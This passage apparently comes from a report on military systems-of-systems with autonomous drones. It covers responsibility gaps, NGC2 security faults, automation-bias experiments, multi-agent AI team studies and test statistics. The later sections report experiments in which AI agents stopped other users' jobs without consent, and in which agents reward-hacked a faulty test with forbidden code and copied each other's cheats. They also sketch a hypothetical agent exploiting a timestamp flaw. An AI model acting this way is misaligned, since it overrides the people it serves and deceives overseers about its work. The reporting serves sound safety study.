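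When responsibility is split, a danger can also go unnoticed. In the valley, the regiment might accept that Drone A's software will sometimes look away from a target, since a short gap matters little in surveillance. The brigade might accept the risk of clearing shots from the map, assuming that a drone will watch the target until the shell lands. But nobody has accepted the risk of firing at a place that nobody is watching. A human drone crew that knew about the shot would probably have kept the camera on the target. The British and American directives don't solve this problem, because they assign responsibility mostly system by system. AI agents may also each rely on the others to carry out checks.

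Ian Sommerville, Russell Lock, Tim Storer and John Dobson worked on responsibility modelling, a way to find such gaps. They started from the view that many system failures are "responsibility failures", in which people or organisations don't carry out a duty that others expected of them. According to the University of St Andrews' *Final Report* on the project, a model contains only responsibilities, the agents who hold them, and the resources those agents use. The researchers kept it simple so that people in industry could use it. Analysts look for weak points with questions based on HAZOP, the deviation technique that Despotou also built on.

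The researchers tried the method on plans for floods and nuclear emergencies, on electronic voting and on national infrastructure. It also unexpectedly helped them work out what information a software system must supply, because agents need information to carry out their responsibilities. The researchers considered the trials successful, but the trials show only that people can describe real organisations this way, not that those organisations fail less often afterwards.

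Here is a model of one shot in the valley, with Drone A flown by autonomous software.

| Responsibility | Who holds it | What the holder needs | If it isn't carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the launcher until the shell lands | Regiment, through Drone A's software | A camera, and a goal that ranks this task first | The scene changes unseen |
| Keep the map current | Contractor | Sightings and position reports | The brigade decides on old information |
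| Agree to the shot or refuse it | Brigade officer | The map and the video | The battery gets no clearance |
| Fire within two minutes or not at all | Ally's battery commander | A valid clearance | The launcher escapes, or a late shell hits someone else |
| Withdraw the clearance if nobody is watching the target | **Nobody** | A warning that the drone has looked away, and a line to the guns | The battery fires at an unobserved place |

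The two-minute limit reduces the danger from the unassigned duty but doesn't remove it. A civilian lorry travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers 1.3 kilometres in two minutes, so it could reach the target from well outside the area shown in the drone's last picture.

The brigade issued the clearance, so it is the natural choice to be responsible for withdrawing it, but it can do so only if it has the resources in the third column. The regiment and the squadron would have to make their software send a warning whenever a drone stops watching a target under clearance, and the battery would have to accept a cancellation up to the moment of firing. This is a seventh requirement for the valley, after the five original ones and the warning about lost identification equipment. An analyst who had not considered that a drone might stop watching its target would have left out the last row of the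 table. The owners would also have to revise the model whenever a member joined or left.

### Partners withhold security and design details

Companies protect trade secrets, and armed forces hide weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. Axelsson found that when owners are reluctant to share details, analysts either work from guesses or wait until the design is difficult to change.

NATO faced this problem in Afghanistan, where each nation that contributed troops at first used its own network, with no common core. In 2010 the Afghan Mission Network became the coalition's main means of communication, and all shared information was put on one network at a single level of secrecy. It connected 48 nations and a force of more than 130,000 people by chat, telephone, video and email. *Re-framing “The AMN”* (Ki-Aries, Faily and colleagues, 2017) examines the network using published accounts and interviews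 with people involved, and classifies it as an acknowledged system of systems, with central management but nationally owned parts.

| Job | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Design the architecture | The network's architecture working group |
| Develop and buy shared capabilities | A NATO agency for command and control |
| Run services in Afghanistan | A NATO agency for communications |
| Supply and maintain the core network | Thales, a defence company |
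| Test whether systems worked together | A coalition testing programme |
| Oversee cyber defence | NATO's cyber defence authority |
| Fund and operate national systems, and make older ones fit | Each nation |

The coalition gave someone the job of testing the interfaces. Planners described the coalition's work as "mission threads", such as medical evacuation, and testers examined whether the combined systems could support a whole thread. This tests a network better than checking each product against its own specification. But the network's authority generally ended where each nation connected to it, and national policy governed data that passed beyond that point.

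Commanders also had to change attitudes from "need to know" to "share to win". They had concluded that restricting information was the greater risk, though national limits on sharing still complicated matters. The technical problems were minor compared with the cultural and human ones. Ki-Aries and colleagues wanted to show how to classify and model such a network, so they did not compare failures before and after its introduction. Their study is good evidence of how 48 nations divided the work, but not of how much more dependable the result was.

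The network mostly carried messages between people, who could ask each other to explain anything odd. To rely on another nation's autonomous drone, a brigade would need to know the drone's goals, what it gives up first and when it stops. The drone's owner would particularly want to keep these details from an enemy. As a compromise, the squadron could use an interface contract to guarantee that Drone B always gives a warning before it leaves a target under clearance, and let the others test this, without revealing how the drone's software ranks targets.

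### Security faults in the US Army's command network

Sharing can also go too far. Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the US Army's prototype for connecting soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising it, wrote in an internal memo that the Army should treat it as "very high risk". BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters report, describes the faults that Chiulli listed:

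- Any authorised user could open every application and all data, whatever the user's clearance.
- The system kept no log of what users did.
- It ran outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 severe code vulnerabilities, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities awaiting assessment.

In *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Pomerleau quotes Chiulli, who thought there was "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without oversight. The missing log would matter even more with autonomous members. If someone altered a sighting and software then sent a drone to the wrong place, investigators could not tell whether the cause was tampering or a poor decision by the software.

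The Army replied that it had mitigated several of the risks. Anduril, the company leading the prototype, called the memo outdated, and its partner Palantir said its own platform had no vulnerabilities. By August 2026, every application had to pass code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before use, officials told Axios (*How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026). That requirement addresses the complaint about unassessed applications. However, all these assurances come from people responsible for the network, and they aren't an independent test of the access controls and logs.

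Monitoring tools had also detected unusual behaviour in one application during testing and automatically quarantined it. Such a tool improves security but can reduce availability. If it cut off the valley's tracking service, everyone would lose the map. The owners would need to agree beforehand which services a tool may disconnect without approval, and what the others should do in the meantime.

In the largest trial, in July 2026, about 10,000 soldiers used NGC2 for ten days in the Mojave Desert. The network combined more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers. According to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026), soldiers valued the live position tracking but reported overheated equipment and fairly frequent connection problems. Some soldiers cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Axios found others keeping whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use their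 tablets. If each of 60 suppliers issued one update a month, such a network would change twice a day on average.

GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), an audit published three weeks later, reports that the Army gave each of NGC2's four layers (applications, data, computing infrastructure and data transport) its own programme manager. The Army hoped to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, but had neither a detailed schedule nor a full cost estimate, both of which it agreed to produce. Meanwhile, units will have different combinations of layers. *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the corps is getting the transport and infrastructure layers first, whereas I Corps is to get all four. *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the Army awarded nine companies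 $93.6 million in October to build applications. A week later, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says* (Ceder, 2026) reported that the commander responsible for fielding the system said the pace would depend on resources.

GAO's auditors read plans and test reports and interviewed officials, so they could establish which plans and estimates were missing. They did not test whether the network would survive jamming. One Army evaluation they cite described data transport as "resilient and effective", although the testers had not stressed it to its full capacity. Journalists can document a fault that officials might prefer not to publicise, as they did with the memo and the drone boats. But they can't work out how often something fails from a few days at an exercise or a dozen confidential sources. They would need records of every attempt, including the uneventful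 ones.

### New commands and faster buying

American officials have responded to divided ownership mainly by reorganising. The Pentagon replaced its programme offices with "portfolio acquisition executives", each in charge of a group of related capabilities. This change could prevent another split like the Switchblade's. The Pentagon also abolished its formal process for setting joint requirements, which Steckler describes as slow but useful for defining what the military needs. A single office does not guarantee success, as the F-35 fighter has had one since 2001 and still ran more than a decade late and $250 billion over its original cost.

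In June 2026 the Army also chose Anduril to lead the common data layer, NGC2's most important shared part, and moved Lockheed Martin into a supporting role. The two companies had been testing parallel versions with different divisions. Suppliers now have one company to go to when their data don't match, but they also depend more on that company.

On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities" to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems in all the armed services. It is meant to combine buying with operations, so that soldiers and engineers can adapt equipment together. A temporary team, Project Agincourt, is preparing for it. The target date is 1 October 2027, and the department still needs legislation from Congress (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The day after Hegseth's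 speech, the acting Army secretary ordered the creation of a separate Army command for future and autonomous systems.

If one command owned both drones in the valley, it could order each to cover a different half, and a regiment and a squadron would not have to negotiate. But the patrol's position reporter, the contractor's map and the ally's guns would still belong to others, and someone would have to manage the boundary between the new command and the Army's own.

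Trials have started to combine more kinds of machine. At Fort Bragg in August 2026, soldiers in Project Sandhills 2.0 used drone swarms, autonomous trucks, mine detectors, robotic breaching equipment and counter-drone tools together to work on getting through an obstacle under attack. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that a person had to authorise the use of a counter-drone turret's weapon. This keeps human judgement in one important decision, but it doesn't settle what happens if a truck and a drone swarm both need the same gap in the minefield or the same radio frequency.

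Steckler sorts the obstacles to wider use into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration and human oversight. Integration, which includes training, trust and the management of crowded airspace and radio frequencies, is possibly the hardest. Steckler expects a major war to remove most political and bureaucratic obstacles but not to make integration simple. The evidence comes from interviews, published examples and Steckler's own service, so it is better at showing how each obstacle works than how much delay it causes.

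### Fielding quickly or settling ownership first

Dan Driscoll, the Army secretary, said at the end of the desert trial that the greatest risk was "not moving fast enough", according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). Anduril's Zach Kramer had similarly said in Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025) that the company was not waiting for "some sort of perfect system". Soldiers find problems that a specification would probably miss. For example, an early version of the NGC2 tablet made them type long passwords in combat gloves inside moving vehicles, and the suppliers redesigned the login after commanders complained.

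Delays in fielding equipment can also be deadly. Steckler attributes hundreds of deaths to the years US forces in Iraq waited for vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs. Ukraine has cut its approval time for uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that if something goes wrong, "we simply stop using it".

Others want more settled in advance. Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Seek To Fence Off Half Of NGC2 Funding* reports that Congress moved to withhold half of NGC2's fiscal 2026 funds until the Army explained its plans for acquisition, testing, integration and fielding. A writer for War on the Rocks supports removing unnecessary rules but asks whether the Pentagon can evaluate systems before deploying them. A Pentagon board can now waive testing requirements that aren't set by law, and in May 2025 the department cut its operational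 testing office's staff by nearly 74%. Steckler would accept field testing for cheap machines with narrow tasks, but wants thorough testing of more complex ones, minimum interoperability standards, and clear roles within each buying office.

The argument for speed is strongest when users can discard a part that fails, as they can with a cheap drone but much less easily with a shared map on which five other owners rely. Settling ownership also needn't take as long as a test programme. The regiment and the squadron could probably agree in a day who fixes clashes between their drones and what a silent drone does, then start using the re-tasking software and improve it as they go. Establishing the duty to withdraw a clearance could take months, because it requires the ally's consent and changes to several owners' equipment. The brigade should still wait for it before letting software clear shots,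 because otherwise it might discover the problem only after a shell had hit someone the drone was no longer watching.

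## Experiments on human supervisors and on teams of AI agents

If the brigade let software approve shots, it would probably keep an officer at the screen to stop the bad ones. It would also choose AI agents (programs that pursue a goal on their own) that had each passed their own tests. These precautions assume that a person will catch the machine's errors, and that agents that behave well alone will behave well together. Researchers have tested both assumptions in experiments, where they control when the machine makes an error and can count how often anyone notices. But many of the tasks were civilian, and none of the experiments involved a real enemy.

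### Automation bias and situation awareness

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid more than its reliability justifies. In an error of commission, someone acts on wrong advice, as the Patriot crews did when they trusted their computer's labels. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because no alert came, as when a drone stops observing a target under clearance, no warning sounds, and the officer doesn't notice. People can also make the opposite error, called algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than their own judgement.

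Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. People find it harder to maintain when they watch a machine do a job than when they do the job themselves, because they no longer have to look for the information. An officer who takes over from failing software after three quiet hours may have only a minute or two to work out where everyone is.

Better displays may help human supervisors. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) compared ways of alerting people who were monitoring autonomous ground and air vehicles. Participants were more aware with touch signals, alone or combined with a visual display, than with the visual display alone, and their workload was no higher. However, they rated their own awareness and may not have known when they had missed a hazard.

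### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their features. After five practice rounds, they identified aircraft in ten rounds with the features partly or fully hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its recommendation was correct.

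Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI produces overconfidence in it, which more knowledge corrects. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the chance of switching by less than two percentage points.

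These figures count switches to right and wrong answers alike, so they aren't error rates. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. The researchers also couldn't assign participants a background in AI. The curve therefore doesn't show that a short course would make a brigade officer too trusting, but it is a reason to retest officers afterward.

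In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants, of similar age, who had attended university. Except for the practice scores, the table covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
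| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds where the AI was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Didn't switch when the AI was right, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the civilians, even after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training helps but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets were volunteers, and they took the test three years after the civilians.

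Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as algorithm aversion, which is doubtful. The AI was right in about half the rounds, so the cadets' figure would mean that they rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. A cadet who started with a wrong answer and kept it when the AI agreed would also have changed nothing, and so would not count as biased. That case matters in the valley, where a false patrol position could mislead both the software and the officer. A brigade should therefore count wrong final decisions instead of changes of mind.

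The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Trusting a tested system is sensible if the tests fit the task, but Drone B's software might have been tested extensively over an airfield and then used in a valley.

### Soldiers using a targeting aid

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describes an experiment closer to real targeting. The researchers replicated the interface and functions of an AI targeting aid in military use and tested the replica on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation.

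This is evidence that soldiers don't automatically approve whatever a machine suggests, but it doesn't show that they can tell good recommendations from bad ones. An officer who distrusted every recommendation would also seem cautious and would avoid automation bias, but the brigade would gain nothing from the software. A simulation study of lethal decisions published by the Australian Army Research Centre suggests that people may sometimes ignore an aid's output entirely.

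### Supervising several uncrewed vehicles

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) asked 193 students and members of the public to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. An automated aid recommended one after weighing travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. Its advice was correct in 65% of missions for some participants and 90% for others. Some participants also saw how the aid had calculated its scores.

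The extra detail made people faster and more accurate. With it, they were no longer more likely to reject good advice from the less reliable aid than from the more reliable one, but they were still more likely to accept bad advice from the more reliable aid. A probable reason is that people stop checking an aid that is nearly always right. Improving the clearance software could therefore make the officer worse at catching its remaining errors, so the brigade should measure the officer's performance again after each improvement.

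Participants had up to a minute for one decision at a time and learned immediately whether they had been right. An officer in the valley would have several things to watch and might not learn for days whether a decision was right. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, a study with expert operators, found that one person could monitor the health and status of up to 15 uncrewed aircraft but manage the missions and sensors of no more than three. Two drones are within both limits, but a swarm would exceed at least the limit of three. The limits depend on the mission and the automation.

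Fatigue can also weaken a human check. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, participants looked for undersea threats. Automatic cues did not improve their performance when they were alert, and tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. A brigade that tests its officers only when they are rested would miss this effect of fatigue.

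### A performance figure for the officer

An argument for delegation that relies on an officer needs to include a measure of how well the officer performs. Suppose the software recommends 1,000 shots, of which 20 are wrong. Let $c$ be the share of wrong recommendations that the officer stops, and $r$ the share of right ones that the officer refuses. The network then fires $20(1-c)$ wrong shots and withholds $980r$ right ones. The figures below are invented.

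| Officer | Stops wrong shots ($c$) | Refuses good shots ($r$) | Wrong shots fired | Good shots lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 40% | 1% | 12 | 10 |
| Careful | 90% | 5% | 2 | 49 |
| Averse | 95% | 40% | 1 | 392 |

An eighth requirement for the valley could be that the officer stops at least 90% of wrong recommendations and refuses at most 5% of right ones. Errors should be about as rare in the test as they are in service. In the aircraft experiments about half the advice was wrong, which gave participants more reason to stay alert than an officer would have. Rare errors make the test longer, though. To show with 95% confidence that an officer stops at least 90% of errors, the brigade would need a test with 29 errors in which the officer stops them all, since $0.9^{29}$ is about 0.047. At an error rate of 2%, that takes about 1,450 recommendations, or two days of continuous work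 at one every two minutes. Several officers could share the work, but the result would then apply to the group.

The brigade also needs a separate figure for each important type of error. An officer might stop nearly every shot at a farm lorry that is visible on the video, but almost no shots based on a wrong patrol position, because nothing on the map shows that the position is wrong. An average would hide the second problem. More training wouldn't fix it, because the officer would need another source of information, such as a radio call to the patrol.

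### Who checks the whole when agents share the work

Most of the new experiments on teams use agents built on language models, which are programs trained to generate text and can also write code and send messages. A drone's route planner may work quite differently, so the percentages would not carry over to it, but dividing the work may still cause failures in the same way.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running the same model. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No software could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose what to give up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting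 the safety goal meant treating at least 27 of them at $4,000 each. Even if the other patients cost $500 each, the average would be $1,445.

In each team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who couldn't message each other. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the teams' software caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than software from a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence that a team will do well on another.

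Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which agents that would each prevent a harm if working alone fail to prevent it as a group. They had another model read the records of each run, and it found that teams tested the assembled software on real data less often than single agents did, and less often noticed or tried to fix the harm. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for these behaviours. This doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers observed them and did not assign them. In the news task, the same behaviours explained only about 16% of the gap, and that share was not statistically significant.

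The researchers then tried to improve the teams. The table gives the average gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points.

| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all agents | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document written by the manager | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| One coder made safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document and safety lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

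Using the document and the lead together was the most reliable remedy, although it did not fully close the gap in the news task. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

The valley has the same weakness, since until the seventh requirement nobody was responsible for withdrawing a clearance when no drone was watching the target. But the experiment's safety lead could change any file, whereas no one in the valley can change the ally's equipment. The brigade does control its own clearances, so it could authorize one officer or program to withhold them, and give every owner a written list of what the network must never do. Cooperation was also easier in the experiment than it would be in the valley, because all the agents ran the same model and worked for one owner.

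### Agents that serve different owners

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested teams in which each user had a separate agent, which is closer to a network with six owners. It compared these teams with a single coordinator serving everyone, using 77 scenarios in four settings where the users had to share something.

In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, while teams achieved 30% if the agents could message each other and 7% if they couldn't. Larger teams also had more idle members. With one OpenAI model, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen. With some models, agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent several times per run. Those runs usually scored higher,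 so a test that measured only the group's result would reward a drone program for overriding another owner's drone.

Communication didn't always help. In a simulated clinic, agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients, and all of them could read shared patient notes. For four of the five models, teams whose agents could not message each other did at least as well as teams whose agents could. When facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams missed some patients, and in 57% of those cases the agent handling the patient had all the facts. This is a problem for NEC's benefits chain, which assumes that better information sharing leads to better decisions. Firm instructions, such as never offering an urgent patient anything but a same-day visit, raised the team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

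The fourth setting involved shared orders and bookings, where one user made a special request. In at least 94% of completed runs, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had seen it before ordering in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues then blocked orders until the agent had read all its messages. With this change, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 73% of the runs they had previously failed, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without it.

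Clearance software could follow the same rule and issue no clearance while it has unread messages about the target. But the experiments had no enemy, and an enemy might exploit this rule to stop the battery from firing by flooding the network with false messages. The rule should apply only to messages from authenticated members. A single coordinator is not a simple option in the valley either, because the ally is unlikely to hand over control of its guns and the owners won't share all their data.

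*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment relevant to the two drones that kept flying to the same half of the valley. Groups of nine agents saw the same record and had to divide themselves between options. Giving each agent a different number raised the average number of completed jobs from 6.0 to 7.25 out of eight for one model and from 5.0 to 7.25 for another, but a third model's agents all kept choosing the same option. Giving all nine agents the same number did not work as well. The regiment and the squadron could likewise give their drones different starting rules, but would have to test whether their software used them.

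### Cheating that spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that cheat to pass an automated check. In 17 experiments, Vaid gave 20,111 agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. Agents could honestly fail that test or report it, but some cheated by writing code that produced the wrong answer, which their instructions forbade.

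When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. When agents could see a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the rejected cheats also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Early warnings worked best. When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% still copied one that the system had accepted. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

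Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and agents had an unusually strong reason to cheat because the faulty test failed every correct answer. The first 14 experiments used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. On a second problem in the large networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated. How far cheating spreads therefore depends heavily on the model and the task.

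Something similar could happen in the valley if its agents could read each other's work. Suppose the tracking service rejects positions more than a minute old, and the regiment's agent finds that it accepts an old position stamped with the current time. The squadron's agent reads the shared log and does the same. Two more systems would then have the position reporter's original fault, because their agents had learned it. The contractor could make this less likely by checking positions against a second source before accepting them, and by removing rejected reports from the log that agents read, though Vaid did not test removal. A drone that follows fixed rules couldn't copy the trick.

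### Testing the team as a team

A ninth requirement for the valley would be a joint test of the agents before the brigade relies on them together. The regiment and the squadron would have to run the software versions they intend to use, connected to the contractor's map and the brigade's clearance software. The test should include delayed messages, a member that leaves and a member that breaks a rule. It should use a single planner as a baseline if the owners can agree on one. It should measure what matters to the brigade, such as minutes without a view of the launchers and clearances issued too close to the patrol, and record whether any agent overrode another owner's system.

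The owners should repeat the test after retraining any model or adding a third drone, even one that runs the same software as the first two.

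## What tests, hazard analysis and simulation can show before use

The owners need to know how many clean results are enough to end a joint test of the valley's software. For rare failures, that number is so large that they also need hazard analysis, in which people look for ways the network could cause harm, and simulation, in which a computer tries combinations of events that no exercise could stage.

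### How many clean trials are enough

Let $p$ be the probability that the clearance software wrongly clears a shot in any one decision. If the decisions are independent of each other, the software gets through $n$ of them without an error with probability $(1-p)^n$. The brigade wants a test so long that software with an error probability of $p$ or worse would pass it at most 5% of the time. Therefore

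$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{which gives}\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For small $p$ this is close to $3/p$.

| Error probability to rule out | Trials needed, all without error | Time at one trial every two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 100 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 42 days |

To support the one-in-a-thousand claim with 95% confidence, the brigade needs 2,995 trials with no errors, or about 4,740 if it decides beforehand to allow one error.

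Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, showed how quickly this approach becomes impractical. One example was the target for critical systems in civil aircraft of one failure in a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. They also gave a rule for assessors whose only evidence is a clean record: a system that has run for 100 hours without failing has about an even chance of running for another 100 without failing. They concluded that other evidence, such as good development practice and experience with similar products, could not close the gap between what such a record can show and the target.

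### When the trial count misleads

The formula is valid only if the trials are independent. If a drone circles one lorry for an hour, its software might make 30 decisions about that lorry. Software that recognises the lorry the first time will probably recognise it the next 29 times too, so the 30 decisions provide little more evidence than one trial.

The software also has to stay the same throughout the test. If each of the valley's six owners changes something once a month, the network changes every five days on average, so a 42-day test of the whole network would never finish on a single version.

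The trials must also resemble real use, which is difficult to arrange when an enemy can change the conditions. Suppose the software mistakes any lorry carrying a long pipe for a launcher, and one lorry in 5,000 carries one. A test with 2,995 lorries would have about a 55% chance of including no such lorry, and in ordinary traffic the fault would seldom matter. But an enemy who discovered it could send lorries carrying pipes through the valley every day to make the brigade shell civilians. The error rate would then depend on the enemy's choices, so a sample of last month's traffic could not be used to set an upper limit on it.

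Owners who can't repeat every trial after each update may want to count trials of earlier versions. Bayesian statistics allows this, because assessors start with beliefs about the failure rate and revise them as results arrive. If they start by treating every failure rate as equally likely, 2,994 trials without a failure give a 95% probability that the rate is below one in a thousand. If they count 2,000 failure-free trials of the previous version in full, they need only 994 more. If they give those trials half weight, they need 1,994 more. The test results can't determine which weight is right.

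Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-Based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-be-Better One*, found that assessors can be too optimistic if they use their beliefs about the old version as the starting point for the new one, even when they are certain that the new version is better. In an invented example, assessors think the old tracking software is equally likely to be perfect or to fail in one trial in 10 on average. If they carry these beliefs over, 100 clean trials of the new version bring its expected failure rate down to about 3 in a million. But the update may only have made the fault rarer and harder to detect, causing one failure in 1,000 trials instead of one in 10. In that case, 100 clean trials are weak evidence that the fault is absent, and the expected failure rate is about 475 in a million, even though the new version is certainly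 no worse than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues recommend using the least favourable starting beliefs consistent with what the assessors can justify.

### Combinations, chains and shared causes

Estimating a network's dependability by arithmetic from separate tests of each system can give wrong results for several reasons. Owners will be tempted to do it because testing each system alone is much cheaper than testing the network.

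Suppose each of the six parts can be working, slow, silent, or wrong while appearing to work. The network then has $4^6 = 4{,}096$ joint states. There are 15 pairs of parts, each with 16 combinations of states, and each run of the whole network tests one combination for every pair. A few dozen well-chosen runs could therefore include every combination of two parts. They would probably reveal what a wrong position report does to the map. They could easily miss a danger that arises only when three parts are in particular states, such as a wrong position, a silent Drone B and a slow link to the guns. They could also miss one that depends on the order in which things go wrong.

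The earlier figure of 94% for a chain of six parts, each available 99% of the time, assumes that the parts fail independently. For the whole chain to reach 99%, each part would have to be available 99.83% of the time. If the parts only ever failed together, for example in a power cut, the chain would be available 99% of the time. Shared causes of failure are therefore less of a problem in a chain where every part is necessary than in a system where one part is meant to back up another.

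For example, suppose that each drone misses 1% of launchers. If the misses are independent, both drones miss the same launcher once in 10,000 times. Now suppose that a tenth of each drone's misses have a common cause, such as a camouflage net that hides launchers from both cameras. With $q$ for each drone's miss rate and $\beta$ for the shared fraction, the chance that both miss is approximately

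$$\beta q + \big((1-\beta)q\big)^2 = 0.001 + 0.009^2 = 0.00108,$$

or about once in 925.

| Sensors | Share of misses with a common cause | Launchers that every sensor misses |
|---|---|---|
| Two drones | None | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two drones | A tenth | 1 in 925 |
| Three drones | A tenth | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two drones | A twentieth | 1 in 1,700 |

Adding a third drone with the same kind of camera would achieve little. The brigade would do better to fit one of the two drones with a radar that can see through the net.

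Separate tests by the regiment and the squadron can't show whether the drones' misses share a cause, because each would measure a 1% miss rate either way. To show that both drones miss the same launcher less than once in a thousand times, the owners would need to test them together on 2,995 launchers, in conditions that include camouflage.

### Looking for hazards with guide words

Frequent failures soon show up in tests. *Engineering Safety-Critical Complex Systems* (Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly, 2008) explains that safety engineers worry mostly about hazards (conditions that can lead to an accident) that are rare, but not rare enough to ignore. The paper concentrates on hazards between member systems, because existing techniques handle those within a single member fairly well.

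In one example, a reconnaissance aircraft mistakes a civilian car for an enemy tank and reports it. What happens to the car depends on what the other members of the network can do, their orders, the timing, and whether the people involved expect an attack or think there is a ceasefire. Even without such a mistake, normal behaviour by every member can cause an accident if it happens at the wrong moment.

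Guide words, which Despotou applied to the flows in a design, can also help analysts examine such interactions. The University of York's *Controlling interactions with other systems* suggests using "more" for a change in the number of members, "late" for delayed information about a machine's position, and "incorrect" for wrong values in complex messages. In the valley, "more" would lead analysts to ask what happens when a third drone arrives and the re-tasking software has rules for only two. In *System of Systems Hazard Analysis Using HAZOP and FTA for Advanced Quarry Production*, Ul Muram, Javed and Punnekkat add fault trees, in which analysts start from an accident and work backwards to the events that could cause it, alone or in combination. Redmond's *A System of Systems Interface Hazard Analysis Technique* (2007) concentrates on the connections between members and uses the US Ballistic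 Missile Defense System as a case.

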